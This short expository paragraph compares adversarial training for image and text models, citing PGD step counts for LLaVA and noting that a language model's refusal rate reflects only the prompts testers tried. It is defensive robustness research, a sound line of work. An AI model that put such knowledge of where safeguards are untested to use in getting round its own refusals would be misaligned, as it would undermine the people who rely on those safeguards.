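Adversarial training is easier to apply to images than to text because the inner search for adversarial examples takes much less compute. Malik and colleagues needed only three PGD steps per image to train LLaVA, and five steps gave slightly worse results. Defenders of image systems can also report accuracy within a fixed perturbation budget, whereas a language model's refusal rate applies only to the prompts the testers tried.
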